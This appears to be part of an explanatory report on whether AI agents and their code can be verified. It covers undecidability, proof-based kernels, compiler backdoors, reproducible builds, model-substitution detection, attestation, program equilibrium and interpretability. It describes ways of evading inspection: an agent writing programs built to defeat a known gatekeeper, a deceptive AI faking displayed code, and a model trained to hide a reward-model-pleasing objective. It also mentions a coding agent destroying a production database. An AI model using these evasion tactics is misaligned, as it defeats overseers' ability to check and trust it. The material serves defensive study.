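    n = n + 2
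```

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program will open the safe if the conjecture is false and will never open it if the conjecture is true. Somebody who knows a little programming can therefore understand every line and still not know whether the safe will stay shut. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it checked every even number up to about 2 million without opening the safe. A similar program based on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

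In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that even an AI that could modify its own code couldn't do anything its original programming didn't entail. This is true, but as someone replied, the hard part is predicting everything the original programming entails. The Goldbach program's four lines determine whether it will open the safe, but nobody can work out whether it will.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

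Pérez-Acle mainly studies a gatekeeper who decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and take as long as necessary, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine could check in finite time. For each of three rules the gatekeeper might enforce, Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks the rule and for every program that follows it.

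| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program has read | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program will open the safe, a gatekeeper can confirm this by running it until it does. The number of steps it took is evidence that anyone can check by running the program for that many steps. But a program that hasn't opened the safe after a thousand steps might still open it at step 1,001. For some programs a proof can rule this out, but no method can find checkable evidence for every program that never opens the safe, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

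The rule about answering requests is harder to check, because a failure to answer leaves no record either. Suppose a program receives request number n, simulates another program, M, for n steps, and replies only if M is still running. If M never stops, every request gets an answer. If M stops at step 5,000, only the first 4,999 requests do. An answered request is no evidence that the next one will be answered, and a request that has gone unanswered for a week may still get an answer tomorrow.

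Leaks of secret information are hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose a program publishes its report immediately if it has read one memo, but if it has read the other, it first simulates M and publishes the same report only if M stops. An observer who sees one report and one blank page can't tell whether the second report is late or will never come. If it never comes, the blank page reveals which memo the program read.

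Pérez-Acle proves a general result behind all three cases. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category only if a finite record of its visible behavior would settle the matter, whatever the program did later. "Opened the safe" meets this condition, but "never opens the safe" and "answers everyone" do not. Pérez-Acle's practical advice for people who write rules is that a gatekeeper can confirm that a program has met a requirement to publish a signed statement before acting, because the statement is there to see.

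A gatekeeper who approves only safe programs must also leave some safe ones without approval. One example is a program that searches for evidence, of the kind the gatekeeper accepts, that it is itself safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the safe, and the gatekeeper would have approved an unsafe program. Since this gatekeeper never does that, no such evidence exists. The program therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is safe, but the gatekeeper can never confirm it. Pérez-Acle built programs of this kind for four simple checkers, the longest of which was 409 characters. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

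### Time limits

These proofs allow programs to run forever, but real programs don't. With a time limit of T steps, a gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. The gatekeeper would read the code only to get the answer sooner.

Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can always predict what a program will do and always be right. Given any checker, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction is that the program will open a safe, it does nothing, and if the prediction is that it won't, it opens the safe. The checker is wrong whenever it finishes early enough for the program to act within the time limit. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take as long on this program as the time limit, up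 to a constant factor.

Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the full limit and was right every time. The other seven were faster, and at every time limit each was wrong about the program written against it. One of the seven searched the text for the forbidden instruction, and another flipped a coin. A third simulated the program for half the limit, and the program written against it opened the safe three steps after the simulation ended.

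This partly answers Gwern's question about chess programs. Anybody can predict a chess program's next move by running a copy of it, but there may be no faster way. For the same reason, a gatekeeper who wants to be right about every program might as well run each one in a sandbox and block the forbidden act if the program attempts it.

Real computers have limited memory, but that doesn't help much. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never open it. In principle, this makes the program's safety decidable. But 300 bits, less memory than it takes to store this sentence, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and an infallible checker would need about that many steps in the worst case. Pérez-Acle also proves that an infallible checker needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs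 it checks.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that only 1.6% were unsafe. At every length, at least half of the unsafe programs had opened the safe by the sixth step. Watching for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. For these longest programs, the share missed fell to 2.9% after 16 steps and 0.2% after 32. Watching for 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and watching for 128 missed none.

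Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". Any fixed test will miss some programs. Ordinary programs that misbehave rarely take long to do so, but one written to defeat the test can always wait long enough to pass. Pérez-Acle warns that random strings of instructions don't show how real agents behave, and a real agent's code isn't random. Developers who want to pass an inspection have no reason to add a Goldbach-style puzzle. An agent that writes its own programs, knows how the gatekeeper works and gains by getting past it might have a reason to, and this is the kind of agent that makes inspection seem necessary.

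### Choosing what to check

Defenders of inspection can fairly reply that nobody needs to judge every possible program. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it leaves open how hard any particular one is to judge. A program that prints the date and stops, for example, is obviously safe. Melo and colleagues write that "the keyword here is arbitrary", because developers can choose which AI system to build even though they can't verify an arbitrary one.

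*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 journal article, argues from the work of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. This is partly true of agents that can run code. An agent that will execute any program it receives is a single fixed program, but predicting its response to every possible input would mean predicting every program, which no method can do. Saul, the agent that ran an app business for Bottleneck Labs, spent most of its day issuing commands to an operating system, so its behavior depended partly on the results. But an agent that runs code might still be quite predictable on the inputs it actually receives, and its owner can restrict what code it may run.

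A checker can also avoid mistakes by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe. This deals with the Goldbach program easily. The program contains an instruction to open the safe, nobody can show that it won't reach that instruction, and so the checker turns it away. Pérez-Acle describes what such a checker needs. Let P be the set of all permitted programs, O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the ones that it does admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if

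O ⊆ A ⊆ P

that is, if it admits everything it has to and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this whenever there is some set A between O and P whose membership an algorithm can decide. If the only programs it must admit are ones that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text. The undecidability of P as a whole then makes no difference.

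Engineers already use checkers of this kind. eBPF lets users add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, but its verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Another technique, proof-carrying code, requires a program's author to supply a proof that it is safe, which the recipient's computer checks. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so most of the work is left to whoever wants the program to run.

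A cautious checker rejects some safe programs, though the loss can be slight when the programs are very small. In Pérez-Acle's tests, cautious methods correctly settled whether the safe would stay shut for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, and made no mistakes. Cruder rules reject more safe programs. On another collection of tiny machines, a rule that rejected anything containing the forbidden instruction admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. If a principal wants an agent to do varied and complicated work, a cautious checker may reject most of what makes the agent useful.

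Proof-carrying code also suggests that Kruel's argument is only partly right. A self-improving AI has to predict only the successor it is about to create, not every possible one, and it can skip any change whose effects it can't work out. If it has a proof that a change is safe for its goals, its creators could refuse the change until they have seen the proof, and to that extent Kruel was right that the AI would have no special access to its own workings. But a proof that the successor will keep the AI's goals would reassure its creators only if they already knew those goals were acceptable.

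### Programs with proofs

Programmers already had a provably correct kernel when Kruel's defender wrote in 2012 that they were very close to having provably correct kernels and compilers. An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with full control of the hardware, so any fault in it can do unlimited damage. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a computer-checked mathematical proof that a small kernel called seL4 always behaves as its specification requires. The kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, the code closest to what the processor runs. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* dates the proof's completion to 2009.

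Klein and colleagues use a single line of C to explain why a proof is better than testing:

```
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of this line without an error. But the program fails if x is 0 and y is −1, because it then divides by zero. A good tester would find this case, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of every such case. A formal proof, by contrast, covers all possible inputs.

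The seL4 team wrote three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what it should do, a more detailed specification of how it should do it, derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and the C code that would run. They then proved that each more detailed description allowed only behavior that the one before it allowed. As a result, anything they proved about the abstract specification in a suitable logical form also held for the code. If the team's assumptions are right, the kernel will never crash, never freeze in the middle of a request and never run code that an attacker has inserted into it.

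The proof was possible because the team designed the kernel with proof in mind. They limited the data shared between parts of the program, avoided having several things happen at once, and moved as much as they could out of the kernel. They verified only a single-processor version. This supports the expectation that AI developers will make their systems easy to debug, at least if the developers are willing to accept such limits. Klein and colleagues considered the method feasible for programs of about 10,000 lines, but said it was not cheap.

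A proof like this would also account for an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching, because it covers the inputs that arise only then. According to Trustworthy Systems, the team proved that seL4 implements its specification "and nothing more", so the proof also rules out hidden extra functions like those that win the Underhanded C Contest.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the program that translates C into instructions for the processor, was correct. One way to remove this assumption is to use CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source code does. Colias Group's *binary verification* (2025) explains that CompCert did not suit seL4 because its output runs more slowly than that of GCC, the usual compiler, and its proof uses a different logic and mathematical account of C from seL4's. The seL4 engineers instead compile with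 GCC and then prove that the resulting machine code matches the C.

Proofs about a program always rely on some assumptions, for example about the hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that faults can still occur where the proofs rely on assumptions, but argues that listing every assumption leaves much less to check before trusting a system. Someone checking seL4 can look at a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code.

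### Parts that must halt

Melo and colleagues propose applying the same idea to AI. Developers would start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties. They could then build an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction. Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps, since nobody can judge the output of a program that never finishes.

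A basic neural network meets the second requirement. It carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input, so it always stops. In principle someone could check it by trying every input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. A 100-character message, at 8 bits per character, has 2^800 possible values.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. Let M be the model, i the input, and J a "judge", a program that returns true if an output is acceptable for that input and false if it isn't. The system works as follows:

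- Calculate the model's output, o = M(i).
- If J(i, o) is true, release o.
- If J(i, o) is false, release a fallback output that J is known to accept, such as a refusal.

Every output of this system satisfies J whatever is inside M, even if the model is deceptive, so nobody has to read its code or weights. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining J.

Agents raise a further problem because they run in a loop, with each output affecting the next input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier preprint of the paper, that a model that always halts may become part of an agent that doesn't, and that judging single outputs guarantees nothing about the agent as a whole. For example, a judge that accepts any payment below $100 will also accept a thousand payments of $99. A better judge could keep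 a running total. To make the whole agent halt, the preprint recommends a counter that forces it to stop after a certain number of steps. Stopping doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as the preprint makes clear, but it ensures that an algorithm could in principle determine whether the behaviour is good.

In an unrefereed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that this works for only one fixed system at a time. He applies Rice's theorem to agents that rewrite their own code, and argues that even when the current version has been proved safe, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version will be. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. He also doubts that a second AI could do the checking, since one capable enough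 to audit the first would need an auditor of its own.

The objection is sound, but like Rice's theorem it is about all possible systems and changes, and it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. A principal can forbid an agent to change its own code, or accept only changes that come with a new proof. This would slow the agent's improvement by an amount that depends on how many worthwhile changes are easy to prove safe.

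### What would the proof have to prove?

All of these methods need a specification, a precise statement of what the program should or shouldn't do. Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs establish exactly what people have stated, which isn't necessarily what they meant or wanted. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4 does what its specification requires, but did not claim that it is secure for every purpose. They write that such a claim would first need a formal definition of "secure", which would depend on the application and cover the people who use the system.

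"Trustworthy" is harder to define than "secure". A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with one request to the cloud provider. An engineer could write a formal rule against that request, because it is a specific event that a program can recognise. The firm also wanted the agent not to destroy anything else of value to the firm, but a program can't recognise such things without knowing what the firm values. The forbidden act in Pérez-Acle's proofs is also a specific event, such as opening a safe, and he notes that it is not a model of harm.

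Honesty is also hard to specify, because whether a report misleads its reader depends on what the reader already believes and how they will interpret it. A specification would have to describe the reader as well as the program, and a proof would be only as reliable as that description. Klein and colleagues faced a much simpler version of this problem with covert channels, which are indirect ways of passing information, such as through the timing of a program's actions. Their proof does not rule out such leaks, because their model of the kernel might not be precise enough to show them.

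People can replace "trustworthy" with something narrower that they know how to define, such as a limit on the number of emails an agent sends. But an agent proven to keep to the limit can still do harm in ways that the limit doesn't cover, which is the problem Kolt described with performance measures. A judge program that could recognise every untrustworthy action would prevent this, but writing one would require solving most of the problem that inspection was meant to solve.

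Narrow specifications are still useful, especially for the program around the model, which people write and can read. For an agent like Saul, engineers could write the payment software so that the agent cannot spend more than its allowance, and prove this without knowing anything about the model's weights. The owner could then rely on that limit, but the proof would not cover whether the agent spent the money sensibly or told the truth about what it had bought.

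## How would anyone know that the code shown is the code that runs?

A proof about source code protects people only if the program that runs matches that code. The computer runs an executable, a file of processor instructions that a compiler makes from the source, and hardly anybody reads it. A reviewer can approve every line of an agent's source code while the machine runs something else, if someone has tampered with the compiler or replaced the executable.

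### A change that appears in no source file

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, addressed this question in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. He began with a harmless example. Programmers write the compiler for C in C itself, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Suppose they want it to accept a new symbol, \v, for a character whose code number is 11. The existing compiler would reject any source code that uses \v, so they write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The resulting compiler accepts \v. They can now replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. From then on the number 11 appears nowhere in the source, but each new compiler inherits it from the executable that translated it.

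Thompson hid a back door in the same way. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password that would let him in as any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source. Anyone could now read the source of both programs without finding anything wrong, but compiling either one still produced a doctored version.

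*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, and that he never released the compiler outside the company. Ten years earlier, Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the same kind of attack in an evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He said the same attack could target other programs that handle programs, or the processor's microcode, where a bug would be almost impossible to detect. His attack is harder to deal with than the entries in the Underhanded C Contest, because even a perfect reader of the source would miss it.

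### Compiling twice

Recompiling a doctored compiler from its clean source does not expose the back door, because the compiler inserts it into the new copy and the same executable comes out. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a different compiler to check the suspect one. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, named the method, formally proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it out.

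Let A be the suspect compiler, S its supposed source code, and T a compiler from somewhere else. The tester first checks that A reproduces itself when it compiles S, and then does the following:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. As a file, X will look different from A, because T translates in its own way. But if S really is A's source, X will behave as A does.
2. Compile S again, this time with X, to get Y.
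3. Compare Y with A. Two compilers that behave the same way turn the same source into the same file, so Y should match A bit for bit.

A doesn't run in any of these three steps, so it can't interfere. If A contains a back door that is missing from S, Y will lack the back door and the files will differ. T may be slow, and may contain back doors, as long as they don't affect the result in the same way as A's. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching back door in whichever compiler the tester picks. The tester can pick that compiler long after the attack, or write a new one in secret.

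When Wheeler applied the method to the C compiler GCC, with a different compiler, icc, as T, the files did not match. After a long search, he found an innocent cause. GCC's build process was copying one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation. Once he corrected this, the files matched exactly. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove sabotage, and explaining one in a large program can take a lot of work.

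A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so any malicious code in the source will also be in the executable. An attacker could also add a self-perpetuating change to one version of the source and delete it from the next, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release. He calls the result more like a legal proof than a mathematical one, because nobody formally proves that compiler T is free of the relevant back doors. Testers can strengthen the evidence by using several unrelated compilers. The method can cover an entire operating system, but it is hard to extend to chips because testers need a way to tell whether two chips are identical, and contracts may forbid even a chip's designers from seeing exactly what the factory put on it.

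### Rebuilding everything else

An attacker can also tamper with a single program while it is being built or distributed, without touching the compiler. In December 2020, news broke that attackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' Orion software during the build, which led to a serious data breach across several branches of the US government. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) describe a defence in *Reproducible Builds*. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and the same versions of the compiler and other components gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent builders can then publish a checksum, a short number calculated from the file, for users to compare with the checksum of their own download.

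Most software needs some work before it builds this way. Many programs record the date of the build, for example, so the file changes every day. Developers of Debian, a large free operating system based on Linux, look for such problems by building each package twice, the second time with the clock 18 months ahead and more than 30 other variations. In 2021 they could reproduce over 95% of more than 30,000 packages. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages", and that the project would block new packages that fail the test from its next release. Gevers later added that the team would consider exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98% of rebuilds for that release succeeded.

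This protects users only if somebody does the rebuilding, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found very few independent verifiers. The verifiers also need software they can trust. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends combining reproducible builds with bootstrappable ones, which build the compiler up from something simple enough to check. For example, the package manager GNU Guix builds more than 22,000 packages starting from a program of 357 bytes.

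Checking that the running code matches the published code does not protect against a dishonest author. In 2024, users of the compression library xz discovered that one of its maintainers, who had sent useful improvements for more than two years, had put a back door in the official release files. Anyone who rebuilt the software from those files would have reproduced the back door.

These methods work for the ordinary software around an AI model. Rebuilding the model's weights, however, would mean repeating the training, which is very expensive, and tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic might still produce different weights. If a developer publishes the weights, people can at least use a checksum to confirm that they all have the same file. But most agents run on models that stay on someone else's servers, where outsiders can't check the file.

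### Which model answered?

A customer of a hosted model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. As *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out, many methods for checking which model produced the reply require access that customers don't have. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested methods that customers might use to detect whether a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model. A provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing the same weights with less precision.

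Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. A single hidden instruction can make it claim to be another model, and models gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. Programs trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish a model from its quantised version, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Standard tests didn't reveal the change either. One version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A statistical comparison of many outputs worked better for the larger models, but was also no better than chance when the provider used the substitute for only 20% of requests.

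A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Like an agent that behaves well only when checked, such a provider can pass these tests no matter how often customers repeat them.

The best software check Cai and colleagues found compares the probabilities a model assigns to each word with those from a known copy. But the provider has to disclose the probabilities and the customer needs a copy of the model, so the check can't be used on closed models. Even an honest provider's results don't exactly match those from a customer's copy. Across 100 questions, with randomness switched off, outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines.

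Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for model substitution in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. Of 24 model offerings from three of the services, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic responses. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed test supports the suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that passing once doesn't mean a service will keep using the same model. Their results also don't show that official providers substitute models.

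A principal who has tested an agent for months has evidence only about the model that was tested. Without proof that the same model is running, this evidence may not apply to the agent that is spending money.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Hardware can provide some of the missing proof through a process called attestation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. When a program starts there, the hardware calculates a checksum of the code, which can also cover the model's weights. The chip signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. Customers who verify the signature and recognise the checksum then know what the sealed area loaded.

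NVIDIA has added this feature to two recent generations of its AI chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running a model with 8 billion weights on a single H100 chip. With one request at a time, the sealed system produced 99 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 117 on the unsealed one, a loss of 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, the loss was under 3%. These figures don't show how much attestation would slow the largest models, which run on many chips at once.

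The main obstacle is that providers have to offer attestation and publish enough for customers to interpret it. A checksum of secret code shows only that the code hasn't changed, but if an auditor has examined the code and published the checksum, customers can confirm that they are using what the auditor examined. Attestation also moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, even though the provider often has the chip in its own building. And if the manufacturer made a bad chip, Thompson's warning about microcode applies.

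Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that hides the weights and that the provider can't later match to different weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from running the committed weights on the customer's input. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal the weights, so even a company with a closed model could supply one.

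Cai and colleagues describe the extra computation needed to produce these proofs for large language models as substantial. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Bottleneck Labs' agent Saul made 1,129 calls in a day. At 15 minutes each, proving the model's part in those calls would take nearly 12 days, and Saul's model is probably much larger than the one zkLLM was tested on. For now, such proofs make more sense for occasional high-stakes decisions or random spot checks than for everything an agent does.

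### What else is running?

Even if a provider proves that a certain program ran and produced a certain answer, another program may have been running alongside it, as in Gwern's warning about a stub. Attestation covers what is inside the sealed area, but not what runs on other computers.

In an online discussion of how AI systems could show each other their source code, one participant suggested that detailed logs could prove that a program ran, but that proving nothing else ran would require knowing how much computing power the other party has. An inspector who knows this can try to use up the spare capacity. Suppose a machine can do 100 units of work per second and the approved program needs 60. The inspector sets puzzles that take the other 40 units to solve but are easy to check, such as finding an input that gives a particular checksum. If correct solutions keep arriving on time, the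 machine has no capacity left for a secret program.

Others replied that the machine's owner might have a faster way of solving the puzzles, or might have made the hardware look slower than it is. The owner could also have a second machine that the inspector doesn't know about. Even if the method worked, the owner would have no spare capacity for emergencies. The participant who proposed the method thought it suited brief negotiations, or relationships in which one side is much more powerful.

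Even if a principal can't rule out a hidden program, they can often keep it from touching their money or files, which may be enough. If only the attested program holds the key to the bank account, and it never releases that key, other programs can't make payments directly. They might still influence the attested program by sending it misleading information.

### Programs that read each other

If inspection could be trusted, two parties could cooperate even if neither had goodwill towards the other. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate why cooperation is difficult. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In this version, the first number in each cell is the row player's score.

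| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If they play only once, two players who care only about their own scores will both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

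In a 2004 paper, "Program Equilibrium", the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz had each player submit a program that makes the choice after reading the other player's program. One such program is:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

If both players submit this program, they each get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate even though they play only once.

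This arrangement is fragile because the programs must match exactly. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect. Two people who want to cooperate but write their programs independently will almost certainly get 1 each.

Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues fixed this in "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014) with a program called FairBot, which responds to what the other program does rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets 0.

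It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem to wait for each other forever. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they don't. It applies to proof systems that can handle basic arithmetic, and can be written as follows:

If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

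Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots therefore find the proof and cooperate. Their code may be quite different, as long as each program demonstrably follows the FairBot rule.

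A program on a real computer can't search for a proof forever, but Andrew Critch later showed that FairBots with limited searches still cooperate with each other if the limits are high enough. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle either, because FairBot, like the cautious checkers in the previous section, defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. So it will also defect against a cooperative program that is too complicated for it to prove anything about, as a large neural network might well be.

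### Faking the code

All this assumes that each program reads the code the other party will actually run. In the online discussion, the person who asked the question could see how one AI might send another a link to its code, but not why the recipient would believe the sender was running that code. Someone suggested testing a copy in a sandbox and comparing its behaviour with the sender's, but a deceptive AI could run the honest program too and pass on its answers until it was ready to defect.

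A player who displays FairBot but secretly runs a program that always defects gets 5 against a genuine FairBot and 1 against another fake. A player who really runs FairBot gets 3 against another genuine FairBot and 0 against an undetected fake. If nobody can check the displayed code, faking is therefore always better, and the players are back in the original dilemma.

The check doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose an honest player detects a fake with probability d and then defects. A faker gets 5 with probability 1 − d and 1 with probability d, for an average of 5 − 4d. Honesty gets 3, so faking does worse than honesty once d is above one half. One participant in the discussion compared this to airport security, which only has to make smuggling hard enough that most passengers prefer to leave their contraband at home. Another replied that airport staff know roughly what smugglers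 might try, whereas an AI may use a trick that its inspector has never thought of. A party that could lose everything by being deceived, instead of a few points, would also demand a far more reliable check.

Another proposal, which a participant attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is for the two AI systems to build a third one together instead of inspecting each other. They do this in a neutral place where both can watch every step. The joint successor acts for both of them and pursues a compromise between their goals. The participant compared it to two people founding a company, or to states setting up the United Nations. Each side has good reason to conceal things about its own system and controls where it would be inspected, but neither has that advantage over a system they build in the open.

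A sceptic thought this only moved the problem, because the parties would have to agree on a design, and either could help build the successor while secretly building a rival or holding back resources. The proposal's defender replied that the successor would outcompete the systems that built it because it would have both sides' support. That seems likely only if both sides hand over most of what they have, and each would have to verify that the other had done so. Building in the open is a good way to verify what code the successor runs, much as a reproducible build is for ordinary software, but it doesn't reveal what else the two parties are running. And if the successor is a neural network, both parties could watch all of its training and confirm every weight without knowing what goals it had learned.

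## What can be learned from the inside of a neural network?

If a developer publishes a model's weights and a checksum confirms that an agent runs on them, an inspector has the right file. Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published, has about 70 billion of them. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, and a person reading one per second without stopping would need about 2,200 years to read them all.

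Reading the whole weights file wouldn't help much. It consists of several hundred large tables of numbers, each labeled with its place in the network, and contains no statement of a goal. A weight of 0.0132 means nothing on its own, because the network spreads each concept over many weights and uses each weight for many concepts. The Goldbach program was easy to read, but nobody could say what it would eventually do. With a weights file, anyone who has enough computing power can see how the model responds to a particular input, but they can't tell why by reading the numbers.

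Researchers therefore mostly study the network while it runs. Llama 3.3 70B splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a list of 8,192 numbers, called activations. Each of the model's 80 layers in turn uses its weights to update these lists. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Because activations depend on the input while weights stay the same, activations are a better place to look for what the model is doing at a given moment. The field that tries to make sense of weights and activations is called interpretability.

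### What the methods measure

Let h stand for the activations for one token at one layer.

A probe is a simple classifier for activations. To build one for deception, a researcher records h while a model produces many honest and many deceptive statements, and then fits a list of numbers w and a constant b so that the score

w · h + b

is usually above zero for the deceptive statements and below zero for the honest ones. On new text, the probe measures how closely the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples. If those examples also happened to be more formal, the probe may partly be measuring formality. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple and boring but effective.

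Steering vectors use a similar contrast to change what the model does. The researcher subtracts the average activations for dishonest responses from the average for honest ones, and adds the difference to h while the model is running. If the model then gives more honest answers, that direction in the activations affects its behaviour. A probe can't establish this, because what it detects might accompany deception without contributing to it. But steering can have side effects, as it did in one of the experiments below.

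A sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of honesty or deception. It is a separate network that learns to approximate activations as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The patterns d, which researchers call features, stay fixed, and training pushes the autoencoder to set nearly all of the amounts f to zero. Then, another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts in which it is active. For example, one feature might be active in text about government regulation. The method measures which features are active and how strongly, but it misses anything the autoencoder didn't learn a feature for, and the labels may be wrong.

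The logit lens translates activations into words. It takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the calculation that normally converts the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words the model would be likely to produce next if it skipped its remaining layers. This works only if the middle layers represent things in roughly the same way as the last one, and in early layers the lists usually make no sense.

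An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An inspector can ask it in plain English what the other model is working on. It is harder to say exactly what an oracle measures, because its answer is one neural network's interpretation of another, and nobody can read the oracle's weights either.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can find out how well these methods work only if they know the right answer, so they train a model to have a secret and ask others to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), they trained a language model to believe that reward models, the programs that score many language models' answers during training, have certain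 biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model catered to these biases and concealed this from users. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its secret, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

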